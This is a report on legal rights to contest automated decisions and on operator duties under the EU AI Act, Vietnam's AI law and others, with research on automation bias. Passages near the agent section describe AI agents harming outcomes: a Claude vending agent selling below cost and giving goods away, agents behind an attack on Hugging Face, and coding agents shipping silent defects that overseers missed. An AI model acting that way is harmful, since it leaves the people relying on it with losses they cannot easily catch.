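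In other respects the Montreal applicant is better protected than a European. Section 12.1 has no threshold of significance, so it covers even trivial automated decisions. Section 11 requires the company to keep the information it used for at least a year, which preserves the evidence she needs. Fasken's *Act Respecting the Protection of Personal Information in the Private Sector Annotated*, a law firm's guide to the reform, lists section 12.1 among the provisions in force from 22 September 2023.

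Unlike the six laws, some other laws and bills require only an explanation or a notice. A Canadian federal bill that would have required an explanation but not human review died in January 2025. In Australia, privacy policies must disclose certain uses of automated decisions from 10 December 2026, but this duty does not include a right to a review.

### California's opt-out

California based its review right on consumer privacy law. The California Office of Administrative Law approved the rules on 22 September 2025, and they took effect on 1 January 2026 (*Notice of Approval of Regulatory Action*, 2025). Jennifer Urban, who co-wrote *The Right to Contest AI*, signed the filing as chair of the state's privacy agency, so one of the right's academic advocates was directly involved in the rules. Companies that already use the technology have until 1 January 2027 to issue the required notices,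 according to Fisher Phillips' *New California Regs Will Impact Your AI and Privacy Policies*.

The rules apply to "significant decisions", which concern lending, housing, education, employment or health care, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025). Before using its tool, the company must tell applicants how the tool works and how the company would handle their applications if they opted out. Applicants can also ask afterwards about the tool's logic and the outcome in their own case.

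According to National Law Review, a company can avoid offering an opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer with authority to overturn the decision. The company, not the applicant, therefore chooses whether to offer an opt-out beforehand or an appeal afterwards. The logistics company would almost certainly choose appeals, which are cheaper.

The company might not need to offer either, because Section 7221 contains a separate exception for hiring tools. The exception applies if the company uses the tool solely to assess whether someone can do the job, and if the tool works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. The applicant in Los Angeles could then get a notice and an explanation but no chance to tell a person about her two-year gap. This comes close to the right to a well-calibrated machine decision that Aziz Huq prefers.

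The agency also narrowed which tools its rules cover. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2024) covered technology that executes a decision, replaces human decision-making or substantially facilitates it. The final definition, which National Law Review quotes, covers only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. If a recruiter relies heavily on a tool's scores but makes her own decision, the draft would probably have covered the tool, but the final rules do not.

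Mondaq's *New CCPA Regulations* sets out a three-part test for human reviewers, who must know how to interpret the output, actually review it in order to decide, and have authority to change the result. This test is more specific than anything in the text of Article 22 of the GDPR, but it leaves companies with the same incentive to add a human reviewer.

The agency narrowed the rules amid political pressure. StateScoop, which covers state government technology, reports that Governor Gavin Newsom and industry groups urged the agency not to overregulate, and that it removed every reference to artificial intelligence from the rules. The campaign group Consumer Watchdog complained that the agency had cut the rules back to reduce business costs, but conceded that Californians would still have more protection than people in most states.

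### What got lost in copying

Some of the losses are single words, as in Nigeria and Kenya, whose laws require consent where the GDPR requires explicit consent. An employer in Lagos could more easily argue that an applicant agreed by submitting the form. In Kenya, the regulator's guidance limits this argument by rejecting consent as a legal basis where one side has much more power or where a service is conditional on consent.

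Section 34 of Nigeria's Act copies the GDPR's words on the existence, significance and consequences of automated decision-making, but omits the "logic involved", the phrase on which the CJEU later based the right to an explanation in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A Nigerian court that wanted to follow the CJEU would have to find another basis for that right.

South Africa kept the requirement to provide information about a decision's logic, but only as a safeguard under the contract exception. *Automated Decision-Making and the Right to an Explanation Under POPIA* (Novazi, 2025) recommends an explicit right to an explanation, a clearer prohibition and independent audits. It also considers whether people need a right to notification. Without one, the applicant in Johannesburg could have a right to make representations about an automated decision but never learn that it had been made.

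Some of these laws also don't guarantee that a human will carry out the review. Brazil's 2018 data protection law originally required review by a natural person, but amendments in 2018 and 2019 removed those words, so another machine could in principle do it. Section 35 of Kenya's law lets a company comply by "reconsidering" the decision, without specifying who must do so. The Kenyan regulator's guidance requires a human with authority to reverse or modify the decision, but a court might not agree that the statute goes so far.

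Copied laws also stay the same when the original changes. Britain has since loosened its own rule, while Kenya keeps the stricter model. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) incorporates the British change into its draft guidance.

### Countries that left the right out

India considered a right to have automated decisions reviewed and decided against it. In 2018 a government-appointed committee under the retired judge B. N. Srikrishna preferred to require companies to set up their own processes to prevent discrimination. The Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 lets people see, correct and erase their data and complain about its use, but not contest an automated decision or have it reviewed. It requires companies to keep data accurate and complete if they are likely to use it to make a decision about someone. Under rules from 2025, large data users designated by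 the government must also check that their algorithms do not endanger people's rights.

Japan also could have added the right when its legislature amended the data protection law in 2020 and 2021, but did not do so either time. The Commission had already found Japan's data protection adequate, which removed one possible reason to include the right.

### Whether people use these rights

Few court cases on the review right outside Europe are well known. One is from Brazil, where in 2024 the Superior Court of Justice considered the case of a driver whom a ride-hailing platform had removed. The court accepted that data protection law entitles drivers to request a review of such automated decisions. The case shows that disputes over the right can reach court, but not how often people request a review or how often they succeed.

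Kenya's experience suggests why people may not complain about automated decisions. Digital lenders there commonly score borrowers by machine, and the regulator has acted against several. In September 2023 it fined the lender Mulla Pride after complaints about threatening calls and messages. Borrowers know when a debt collector threatens them, but they may never learn why their score was low or that a machine produced it. The regulator's 2026 guidance illustrates section 35 with a fictional insurer and hospital. These examples give companies an idea of what the regulator expects, but they are not evidence of enforcement.

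There can be little record yet of how the right is used in California, since existing users of the technology have until January 2027 to comply. Elsewhere, a low number of complaints would be hard to interpret. Companies might be reviewing decisions properly and settling disputes privately, or they might have added a recruiter to the process so that the right no longer applied. Applicants might also not know that their rejection was automated. Outsiders cannot easily tell these possibilities apart, because the South African, Kenyan, Nigerian, Chinese and Quebec provisions do not require companies to publish how many review requests they receive.

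Regulators can act without waiting for a court. In Nigeria, a large company that breaks the Act can face a penalty of up to 10 million naira or 2% of its annual gross revenue, whichever is greater. The regulator can also investigate on its own initiative and order a company to stop processing personal data unlawfully. Such an order could stop the company from using the hiring tool on every applicant in Lagos, which no individual review could do. But the regulator must first find an actual or likely breach of data protection law, and section 37 does not require the company to monitor the tool or keep a means of stopping it.

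## The operator's duty to monitor, override and stop a system

Unlike Nigeria's section 37, the EU's AI Act imposes a duty to monitor, override and stop a system. It splits this duty between the provider, under Article 14, and the deployer, under Article 26.

### What the provider must build in

The software firm must design its hiring tool so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. According to the text of Article 14 on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk website, this oversight should prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. These include risks from misuse the firm could reasonably have foreseen, such as an employer ranking supervisors with a tool built to rank drivers. Oversight matters most for risks that remain after the firm has met the Act's other design requirements, such as those on data quality and accuracy. The firm therefore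 can't sell a badly tested tool and rely on recruiters to catch its mistakes.

The firm can build oversight measures into the tool before selling it, where that is technically feasible, or identify measures for the customer to carry out, such as a weekly check of rejected applications. It can also do both. The measures must be proportionate to the tool's risks, its level of autonomy and the setting in which the customer uses it.

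Article 14 then lists what the people who oversee the system must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The second column below applies the list to a recruiter at the logistics company.

| What the overseer must be able to do | What this could mean for the hiring tool |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | She knows that the tool reads dates but not reasons, and she can see that it rejected twice as many people with career gaps this month as last |
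| Stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output | The screen shows the CV next to the score and reminds her that the score is an estimate |
| Interpret the output correctly | She knows whether a score of 40 is a predicted chance of success or a place in a ranking |
| Disregard, override or reverse an output, or decide not to use the system | She can put a rejected applicant back on the shortlist, or fill the post without the tool |
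| Intervene in the system's operation, or interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure | She can halt a batch of rejection emails before it goes out |

The stop procedure must bring the system to a halt "in a safe state", because an abrupt stop can itself cause harm, as it can in a chemical plant. For the hiring tool, this might mean that no more emails go out and the remaining applications wait for a person to review them. A button that only cut the connection could fail this requirement if the company's software rejected every application without a score.

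Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, give an idea of how much work the design requirements involve. They worked with a bank's compliance and software teams to turn Articles 9 to 15 of the Act, and an annex on technical documentation, into a checklist for recruitment tools built on another company's language model. The checklist has 94 items and 488 questions. One question on Article 14 is how the tool helps an overseer interpret its output, for instance by showing what change to a CV would have changed the score. They argue that a recruiter who does not know why an applicant scored badly can't spot biased reasoning or judge when to override the tool. They leave empirical evaluation of the checklist to future work.

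They also found an obstacle that better design can't remove. The software firm rents its language model, and the AI developer has to give it only high-level documentation, a subset of what it must give regulators. The firm remains legally responsible for the finished tool, so it may have to explain scores to recruiters without knowing much about how the model produces them. Under the Act, the two companies are supposed to close this gap through a written agreement, but a small firm has little bargaining power against a large AI developer.

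### What the deployer must do

Article 26 sets out the logistics company's own duties. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the company must follow the provider's instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A junior recruiter who needed her manager's permission to reinstate anyone would probably not have enough authority. The company must also keep the tool's logs for at least six months and, as far as it controls the input data, make sure they are relevant and representative.

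The company must monitor the tool as the instructions describe. It must suspend use if it has reason to think that the tool, even when used as instructed, may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. It must then tell the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority (the public body that enforces the Act) without undue delay. The company must report a serious incident immediately, first to the provider.

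This partly answers Perez's question about what evidence justifies stopping a machine. The company needs only a reason to suspect a risk, not proof of harm. But Article 26 sets no numerical threshold, so the company still has to judge whether, say, 30 doubtful rejections out of 900 are ordinary error or a reason to suspend the tool.

Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, think these duties are too weak. On their reading, the provider must specify oversight measures, but the deployer doesn't have to implement them and need only observe passively and suspend the system when risks arise. They find this odd because the deployer is closest to what the system does in the world.

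The text can be read more strictly. It preserves the company's freedom to organise its own resources for "implementing the human oversight measures indicated by the provider", which would be strange wording if implementation were optional. If the instructions call for weekly checks of rejected applications, a company that never does them is hardly following the instructions.

### The postponed start

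None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the AI part of the digital omnibus, postponed them a few days before they were due to start on 2 August 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, which include AI used in employment, according to National Law Review. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI that is high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device. The regulation attributes the delay to the late arrival of technical standards and guidance and to member states' slowness in setting up enforcement authorities.

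A less visible provision, which exempts tools already on the market when the duties start to apply, may matter more to the applicant. The software firm can keep selling such a tool without meeting the duties, as long as it does not significantly change the design. An employer could therefore be using an exempt tool well after December 2027. It is unclear whether the firm would lose the exemption if it left its own software unchanged but the AI developer replaced the language model the software runs on.

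The omnibus also relaxed the general duty on providers and deployers to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of "AI literacy". They must now take measures to support it, but the law explicitly does not require them to guarantee any particular level. The logistics company must still choose competent overseers under Article 26, but it no longer has to bring the other recruiters who use the scores up to a set standard.

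### A power to intervene, and who can set it in motion

Suppose the duties apply to the hiring tool and everyone complies. The tool scores 900 applications overnight and emails the rejections, and no human reads the CV with the two-year gap. This alone does not breach Article 14 or Article 26. The recruiter in charge had the training, the information and a stop button, and the law requires only that she be able to intervene, not that she take part in each decision. The rejection may still be prohibited under Article 22 of the GDPR, a separate rule with its own conditions.

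Article 14 requires human involvement in individual decisions for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, which identifies people at a distance, for example by their faces. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The rule does not apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. Lawmakers could also have required human involvement in every hiring decision, but chose not to.

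The applicant does not trigger the duty. The recruiter might intervene because the logs show a jump in rejections, because the provider reports a fault, or because 20 rejected applicants have written to complain about career gaps. Their letters would count as evidence that the tool presents a risk, and the company might have to suspend it. The company would not have to answer the letters or reread any of the 20 applications.

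Under the Act, the company must tell the applicant that it is using a high-risk system to make or assist decisions about her. Punzi and colleagues note that she may also be entitled to a meaningful explanation of the decision under Article 86. Like anyone who suspects a breach of the Act, she can complain to the market surveillance authority. If the authority found that the firm had built no means of overriding the scores, it could make the firm add one, which would benefit later applicants.

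### Vietnam's law

Vietnam already has such a duty in force. Its National Assembly passed the Law on Artificial Intelligence on 10 December 2025, and the law took effect on 1 March 2026. According to Rajah & Tann Asia's *New Law on Artificial Intelligence Takes Effect on 1 March 2026*, a law firm's briefing, the drafters took many of its concepts from the EU's AI Act. Vietnam's rules on high-risk systems have started before the EU rules they draw on. VietnamPlus reports that the science minister, Nguyen Manh Hung, gave a broader reason for the rules, which is that AI is a support tool and humans must keep ultimate responsibility in critical social matters.

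Vietnam divides these duties between providers and deployers much as Europe does. According to the government's translation, VGP's *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), providers must design high-risk systems so that humans can oversee them and intervene. Deployers must monitor the systems and be able to intervene during use. A decree that took effect on 1 May 2026 gave the first detailed guidance on the law, according to Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam Takes Major Step in AI Governance with New Guiding Decree* (2026). The Lao Dong newspaper article *How is the high-risk artificial intelligence system managed from May 2026?* lists what deployers must now do, including monitoring for deviations, risks and incidents and maintaining "human supervision and intervention mechanisms". Neither the law nor the newspaper's list is as detailed as the five abilities set out in Article 14 of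 the EU AI Act.

In some respects the Vietnamese law goes further. Its principles call for humans to oversee, and be able to intervene in, all decisions and actions of AI systems, whether or not the systems are high-risk, although a principle is harder to enforce than a specific duty. The law also forbids anyone to obstruct, disable or falsify the oversight mechanisms it requires. A warehouse manager who switched off the hiring tool's alerts because they slowed down recruitment could personally be breaking this rule, even if the software firm had designed the alerts properly.

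The rules on stopping a system differ too. After a serious incident, developers and providers must promptly apply technical measures to fix, suspend or recall the system, and must notify the authorities. Deployers must record and report the incident and help resolve it, but unlike Article 26 of the AI Act, this article does not require them to stop using the system. State agencies can order a suspension or recall when necessary. A serious incident is one that causes or risks significant harm, including harm to human rights. A single mistaken rejection would therefore probably not qualify, but the screening out of a whole group might.

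Vietnam also gives most systems that were already in operation when its law took effect until 1 March 2027 to comply, and those in health care, education and finance until September 2027. In the meantime, the authorities can request the suspension of a system that risks causing serious harm. The EU, by contrast, has set no deadline for a private company's existing hiring tool, as long as its design stays the same.

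Whether the Vietnamese duties cover hiring tools depends largely on a government list of 46 high-risk systems, which took effect on 15 August 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Vietnam identifies high-risk AI systems across six sectors* describes how the list applies the law's general criteria. If the logistics company's tool is not on the list, the company probably has only the general duties for lower-risk systems.

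Unlike the AI Act, the Vietnamese law defines "affected person", but this status gives an applicant in Hanoi little help in a dispute with a private employer. For high-risk systems, she is entitled to general public information about how the system works and its risks, excluding trade secrets. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation, records that the decree gives affected persons rights where the state uses AI in administration. The law holds the deployer of a high-risk system liable for damage even if everyone followed the rules, and the deployer can seek reimbursement from the provider or developer. An applicant who could prove a loss might therefore receive compensation, but her application would still not be reconsidered.

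Other Asian laws impose duties on operators. Article 34 of South Korea's AI Basic Act requires human management and supervision of high-impact systems. China's rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, require companies to set up mechanisms for manual intervention, mainly to control the content people see.

### The argument from product safety

The argument for giving operators these duties comes from product safety law. A person who buys a kettle can't test its wiring, and a design fault recurs in every kettle the factory makes. Making the manufacturer find the fault before the first sale is therefore cheaper and safer than waiting for injured customers to sue. The same argument applies to the hiring tool. An applicant sees only their own rejection, while the software firm can test thousands of CVs and correct an unfair rule about career gaps for all its customers at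 once.

The AI Act follows this model closely. As Gardhouse and colleagues describe it, the provider assesses the system against the Act's requirements before putting it on the market, under a procedure modelled on existing EU product safety legislation. The 2026 amending regulation lists several problems that AI poses and ordinary products do not, including bias, unpredictable behaviour and vulnerability to attack. Unpredictability is the best reason for having human oversight as well as testing before sale, because a test can only cover situations that somebody thought of.

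The omnibus has moved part of operator control back into machinery law, where much of it began. AI in machinery will follow the EU's Machinery Regulation instead of the AI Act's detailed requirements. The European Union has told the Commission to add matching requirements to that regulation. These are to apply by 2 August 2028, after which the stop button on an AI-controlled press will come under the same law as the rest of the press.

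The comparison with kettles and presses fits hiring less well. Punzi and colleagues, drawing on work by the legal scholars Marco Almada and Nicolas Petit, note that features of product safety regimes are difficult to reconcile with the protection of fundamental rights. A safety engineer can measure whether a brake stops a train within a set distance, but no one can measure how many wrongly rejected applicants are acceptable. Product safety rules also allow a small remaining risk spread across many users, whereas each applicant has a right not to suffer discrimination.

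### The objection from AI agents

Suppose the software firm replaces the hiring tool, which does one thing and then stops, with an AI agent that reads the applications, searches the web for information about the candidates, emails their referees, arranges interviews and rejects the other candidates. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that Article 14 assumes an overseer can follow what a system is doing in real time and somebody can halt or reverse its actions, and that such control is difficult to establish for an agent like this.

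They argue that agents can work faster and on a larger scale than people can follow, particularly when they interact with other agents, and that nobody fully understands how they reach their decisions. A kill switch shuts a system down when certain events occur, but someone must specify those events in advance, which is often impossible for an agent that meets new situations. Rollbacks, which return a system to an earlier condition, require a clearly defined safe state. If the hiring agent has emailed the applicant's current employer for a reference, her boss knows that she is looking for another job, and stopping the agent or rolling it back cannot change that.

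Gardhouse and colleagues use an experiment by the AI company Anthropic to illustrate how agents fail. Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office vending machine for a month. The agent sold metal cubes below cost, gave discounts to employees who asked for them and offered to deliver products in person. The losses came from a series of decisions, many of which might have looked harmless to an overseer who saw them one at a time. Article 14 gives the overseer a power to override "the output" of a system, which is hard to apply to such a series.

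The experiment gives weaker support to the claim that people can't stop an agent, because nothing in it suggests that Anthropic was unable to switch the vending agent off. When the company repeated the test with improved models and better oversight tools, including a second agent acting as chief executive, the results in its own offices improved substantially. The same system then lost more than $1,000 at the *Wall Street Journal*'s headquarters, where it gave away a games console and ordered live fish. Better oversight may have helped in Anthropic's offices, but so may the newer models, and the improvement did not carry over to a new setting.

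### Replies to the objection

One reply, supported by Article 14's wording, is that the provider of a hiring agent would not necessarily have to make every step understandable to a recruiter. Oversight measures must be commensurate with a system's autonomy, built-in measures are required only "when technically feasible", and the five abilities apply "as appropriate and proportionate". But this flexibility could defeat the purpose of the rule, because a provider that may leave out whatever is infeasible would owe the least oversight for the agents that are hardest to control.

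However, the basic requirement has no such qualification. People must be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use, and measures the deployer carries out can make up for what the provider can't build in. If no combination of measures is enough, the natural conclusion is that the firm may not sell the agent for use in hiring. On this reading, the difficulty of overseeing agents limits where companies may lawfully use them and is not a defect in Article 14.

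The objection to kill switches also applies mainly to automatic ones. Article 14 gives a stop button to a person, who can press it because something looks wrong, even if nobody predicted that problem. That person still has to notice the problem in time and know which system to stop. OpenAI took four days to trace the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face to its own agents, and a stop button would have been little use until then.

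Providers could also make agents easier to stop by limiting what they may do. The hiring agent could score applications and draft emails freely but wait for a recruiter's approval before contacting a referee or sending a rejection. Stopping it would then leave only drafts behind, and it would be in a safe state because it could not take an irreversible step alone. Baum and Laux similarly suggest setting limits in advance. However, Gardhouse and colleagues observe that oversight generally can be costly and can undermine the main reason for using an agent, which is that it works without supervision. A recruiter who had to approve 900 emails might also stop reading them.

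These replies help only where Article 14 applies. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that agents are not necessarily high-risk systems. An agent that books a company's travel would normally fall outside the rule, however independently it acted. Article 55 of the Act places separate duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which may power such agents. Even for high-risk uses, the Act requires outside assessment only in limited cases, so before selling a hiring agent, a firm would usually make the first judgement itself on whether anyone can oversee it.

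## How well human reviewers and human overseers perform

Both a contest right and operator control rely on a person to notice and correct a machine's errors. Under a contest right, a recruiter reopens one rejection because the applicant has disputed it, whereas under operator control, a recruiter watches a hiring tool process 900 applications without being told which results to doubt. In most experiments, people see a machine's advice and decide the case themselves. Neither recruiter does exactly this, so the results should be applied to them with some care.

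### Automation bias

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines *automation bias* as the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) describes two errors that follow from it. In an omission error, a person fails to act because the machine raised no alert. In a commission error, a person follows the machine's wrong advice despite evidence against it.

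A recruiter makes an omission error if she lets a month of bad rejections pass because her screen shows no warning. She makes a commission error if she reads about an applicant's ten years of experience but confirms the rejection because the score is low. Overseers are probably more likely to make omission errors, and reviewers to make commission errors.

In 2010, the psychologists Parasuraman and Manzey attributed automation bias to how people divide their attention, according to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026). The paper suggests that language models may worsen this bias because their fluent explanations make their advice more credible.

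People also sometimes trust machines too little. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) mentions algorithm aversion, which leads people to trust a machine less than a human even when the machine is more accurate. A recruiter who often overrules the tool is therefore a good overseer only if she overrules it in the right cases.

### Deciding with a machine's advice

Much of the debate goes back to experiments on pretrial risk scores, which some American courts use when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial. For one of these experiments, *Disparate Interactions* (2019), Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, to predict defendants' risk. *Do I Look Like a Criminal?* (2020) reports that participants given a risk score were more likely to predict a higher risk for black defendants.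 It adds that another experiment on the same website, by Dressel and Farid, found no effect of race on people's predictions.

In his later review of this research, Green accepts that a machine's advice can make people's predictions more accurate, but finds that people usually depart from it at the wrong times. He finds the same pattern outside the laboratory. American judges often override recommendations to release defendants, and they are often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. Police in London, by contrast, trusted live facial recognition too much, judging its matches to be correct at three times the true rate.

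Wrong AI suggestions can mislead professionals too. The EDPS describes a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, radiologists at every level of experience were significantly less accurate. In a 2021 experiment, 220 clinicians choosing antidepressants for fictional patients made worse choices when a wrong recommendation came with a simple explanation. This is a difficulty for laws that rely on explanations to help people catch mistakes.

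The experiment closest to the warehouse case is a 2025 study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, which the EDPS also reports. It involved 1,400 professionals in human resources and lending. Some received recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias, some from a system not designed to do so, and some received none. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. They were following what they took to be their employer's wishes, so paying closer attention would not have solved the problem.

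*BiasLab* (2026) describes a hiring experiment in which people who saw recommendations from a racially biased AI chose the candidates it favoured up to 90% of the time. People without AI help chose candidates from different groups at equal rates.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* summarises a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work. If the logistics company's software lets a recruiter confirm a rejection with one click but requires a written justification for reversing it, she will probably reverse fewer rejections.

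Some of this research may exaggerate the problem. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Several of the nine used Mechanical Turk workers who had no stake in the task and knew little about it. Studies of experts doing something close to their real work found much weaker evidence of bias, or none. Expertise is not always enough, as the radiologists show, but these online workers are a poor substitute for recruiters, who have to work with the people they hire.

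Child protection offers some encouraging evidence from real workplaces. Green acknowledges that staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of the errors made by a tool that scores reports of child neglect. In the field experiment *Better Together?* (2025), staff at another child protection agency saw an algorithm's risk scores for some children but not for others. The scores reduced racial disparities in harm among children whom the algorithm rated as lower risk. This supports combining people with algorithms, but it does not show that the staff caught the algorithm's mistakes.

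### The reviewer of a contested decision

None of these experiments tested people as contest reviewers, who know from the start that somebody disputes the result. Green nevertheless doubts that such reviews help much. People have to request a review after the harm has happened, many lack the knowledge or means, and a remedy can be slow. He also expects reviewers to judge the machine's output as badly as everyone else does.

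That last inference seems too strong for the applicant with the two-year gap. Once she has explained the gap, the reviewer has better information than the tool and doesn't have to predict better than the tool from the same CV. But the reviewer still has to weigh the new information properly, and Green cites experiments in which people paid more attention to whatever the algorithm emphasised. A low score for career gaps could make the gap seem important even after she has explained it.

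A company could hide an AI system's score from the reviewer until she has recorded her own view. Green and the EDPS both see promise in asking people for their judgement before showing them the machine's. This is easier when reviewing a contested decision than in live supervision, since the reviewer handles few cases and can usually spend longer on each.

The reviewer also needs to be somewhat independent of the original decision. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends that nobody oversee an output if they benefit from its approval. This would rule out a recruiter whose manager wants the vacancy filled by Friday, however carefully she read the application.

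### The overseer of a running system

Live supervision asks a person to check a machine that a company installed because it does the task better than a person, a problem the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge identified in 1983. Checking is harder when the machine goes a long time without an error, because people stop paying close attention. The EDPS gives the example of an Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 while its safety driver was watching a television show on her phone. American investigators also blamed Uber, whose system did too little to keep her attentive.

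AI agents raise the same problem in office work. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to supervise an agent that wrote computer code. Each participant completed six short programming tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, and in two others it was wrong and visibly failed an automatic check. In the remaining two, the code had a silent defect, meaning it was wrong but passed the check. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that the check covered only basic functions.

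Participants readily found the errors that the check had flagged, but they fixed only 28 of 71 defects that it had not flagged. In 34 of the 43 misses (79%), they rated their confidence in their work at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Participants did at least one check beyond the compulsory one in 65 of the 71 cases, but many of these checks could not have revealed the defect. In one task, the agent had to keep a running total of a customer's charges, and its code ignored refunds. Entering a charge and an equal refund would expose the mistake, because the total should then be zero, but rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code might not. Participants produced evidence that could reveal the defect in 35 cases, and they misread it in five of those.

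For anyone auditing oversight, a log showing that a recruiter opened files and ran checks is weak evidence that she was looking for the right thing, and her own confidence is even weaker evidence. Time spent was a better sign, since participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it.

Skill at the underlying task also mattered. Beginners fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. By analogy, the hiring tool's overseer should above all be good at judging warehouse supervisors.

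A visible failure seemed to make participants more alert for a short time. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct result came in between. The second figure comes from six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the finding suggestive. The overall success rate also depends on which defects were tested, because detection rates for individual defects ranged from 8% to 75%. Participants also had an advantage over most overseers because they examined one short program at a time.

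### Green's case against relying on oversight

Green examined 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms. He argues that people can't provide this oversight, and that the policies therefore make bad systems look acceptable.

Green's main example is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 ruling by the Wisconsin Supreme Court. The court worried that a risk score used in sentencing could be inaccurate or unfair, but allowed it because judges could exercise discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence on the ground that he would have received the same one without the score. Green finds this reasoning circular. A court has no reason to use a score that may never change a sentence, and if the score may change one, a judge's discretion does not correct the score's faults.

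Oversight can also shift blame onto the people who use a system. Detroit police arrested a man because of a clearly wrong facial recognition match. The technology companies and the police chief blamed the investigators, although the chief admitted the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green thinks the people who bought and sold such a system bear more responsibility than the officers who used it.

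He proposes that an agency justify an algorithm in writing before adopting it. The agency would have to show that the algorithm is suitable for the decision and provide evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could not use the algorithm without approval. The proposal would rule out some uses, such as facial recognition by the police, no matter how accurate the system or how careful the officer.

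The argument applies less well to a private employer, since nobody votes on a logistics company's software. The company could still test, before buying the tool, whether recruiters who use it choose better supervisors than recruiters who don't. Green's critique also concerns people who judge individual decisions as an algorithm produces them, so it applies less to an overseer who studies a month of results and withdraws a faulty tool.

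### When oversight helps

The EDPS agrees with much of this, including that oversight can't make up for a defective system. But it attributes many failures to poor working conditions, which an organisation can change. It draws on Sterz and others, who hold that an overseer needs the means to intervene, relevant information, real authority and a sincere intention to reduce risk. The EDPS adds practical requirements such as time and expertise.

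One of its examples illustrates several of these conditions. In Poland, from 2014 to 2019, an algorithm sorted job seekers into three groups that received different levels of support. Employment office advisers could formally override it.

| Condition | What the logistics company could do | What happened without it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Limit how many applications one recruiter checks in a day | Polish advisers had too much work to examine the results properly |
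| Authority | Let the recruiter reinstate an applicant without asking her manager | Some Polish managers discouraged or banned overrides |
| Expertise | Teach her how the tool fails and what the job requires | Judges and police in the Basque Country often lacked the training to interpret a domestic violence risk score |
| Interface | Show the CV beside the score and make reversing as easy as confirming | Polish advisers saw results in a form that made errors hard to recognise |
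| Intention | Reward correct decisions and not the number processed | Australian officials sent out automated welfare debt notices without proper review, under targets that rewarded volume |

These cases show that oversight fails without the right conditions, but they don't show that those conditions are enough to make it succeed. Green points out that training reduces automation bias without eliminating it. In the coding experiment, the share of silent defects fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after participants saw their first results. The improvement may have come from this feedback, from practice, or from both.

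A company can check whether its own overseers are paying attention. Airport security systems insert fake weapons into X-ray images and tell the screener whether she spotted them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* similarly suggests planting known errors in an agent's output and giving the overseer a break, a different task or more training if she misses them. The logistics company could add a few strong applications with false low scores and count how many of those scores its recruiter overrode. This would provide the sort of evidence Green wants, though he would require it before the tool went into use.

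### Who answers for automation bias under the AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier believe it is the first rule of EU law to name a cognitive bias. The duties in Articles 14 and 26 fall on the software firm and the logistics company, so neither article makes the recruiter herself answerable for the bias.

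The software firm has the only explicit duty concerning automation bias, but it controls only some of the causes. It designs the screen and writes the instructions, while the logistics company decides how many applications the recruiter handles and how well to train her. Laux and Ruschemeier read Article 26, which requires competent and properly supported overseers, as making the deployer, here the logistics company, responsible for the causes it controls. This reading is plausible, but the article does not state it explicitly.

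They also reject the idea that a provider could comply with a warning notice alone, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. A provider that breaches Article 14 risks a substantial fine once the duties apply.

Proving a breach would be difficult. One bad decision rarely shows that the recruiter deferred to the machine, since she may have considered the case herself and agreed. An expert might look for signs of deference in the records, such as approvals a few seconds apart.

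It may also be unclear what the right decision was. In an example that Laux and Ruschemeier discuss, a provider says its tool should select women at no less than 80% of the rate for men. Ten men and ten women apply, and the tool picks four men and three women, so the women's rate is 75% of the men's. An overseer who accepts this result may have trusted the tool too much, or she may have reasonably concluded that a difference of one person means little in such a small group.

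Complying with these duties would not settle whether the decision about the applicant is automated under Article 22 of the GDPR. Laux and Ruschemeier argue, relying on the SCHUFA ruling, that a decision can still count as automated even if the overseer knows all about automation bias.

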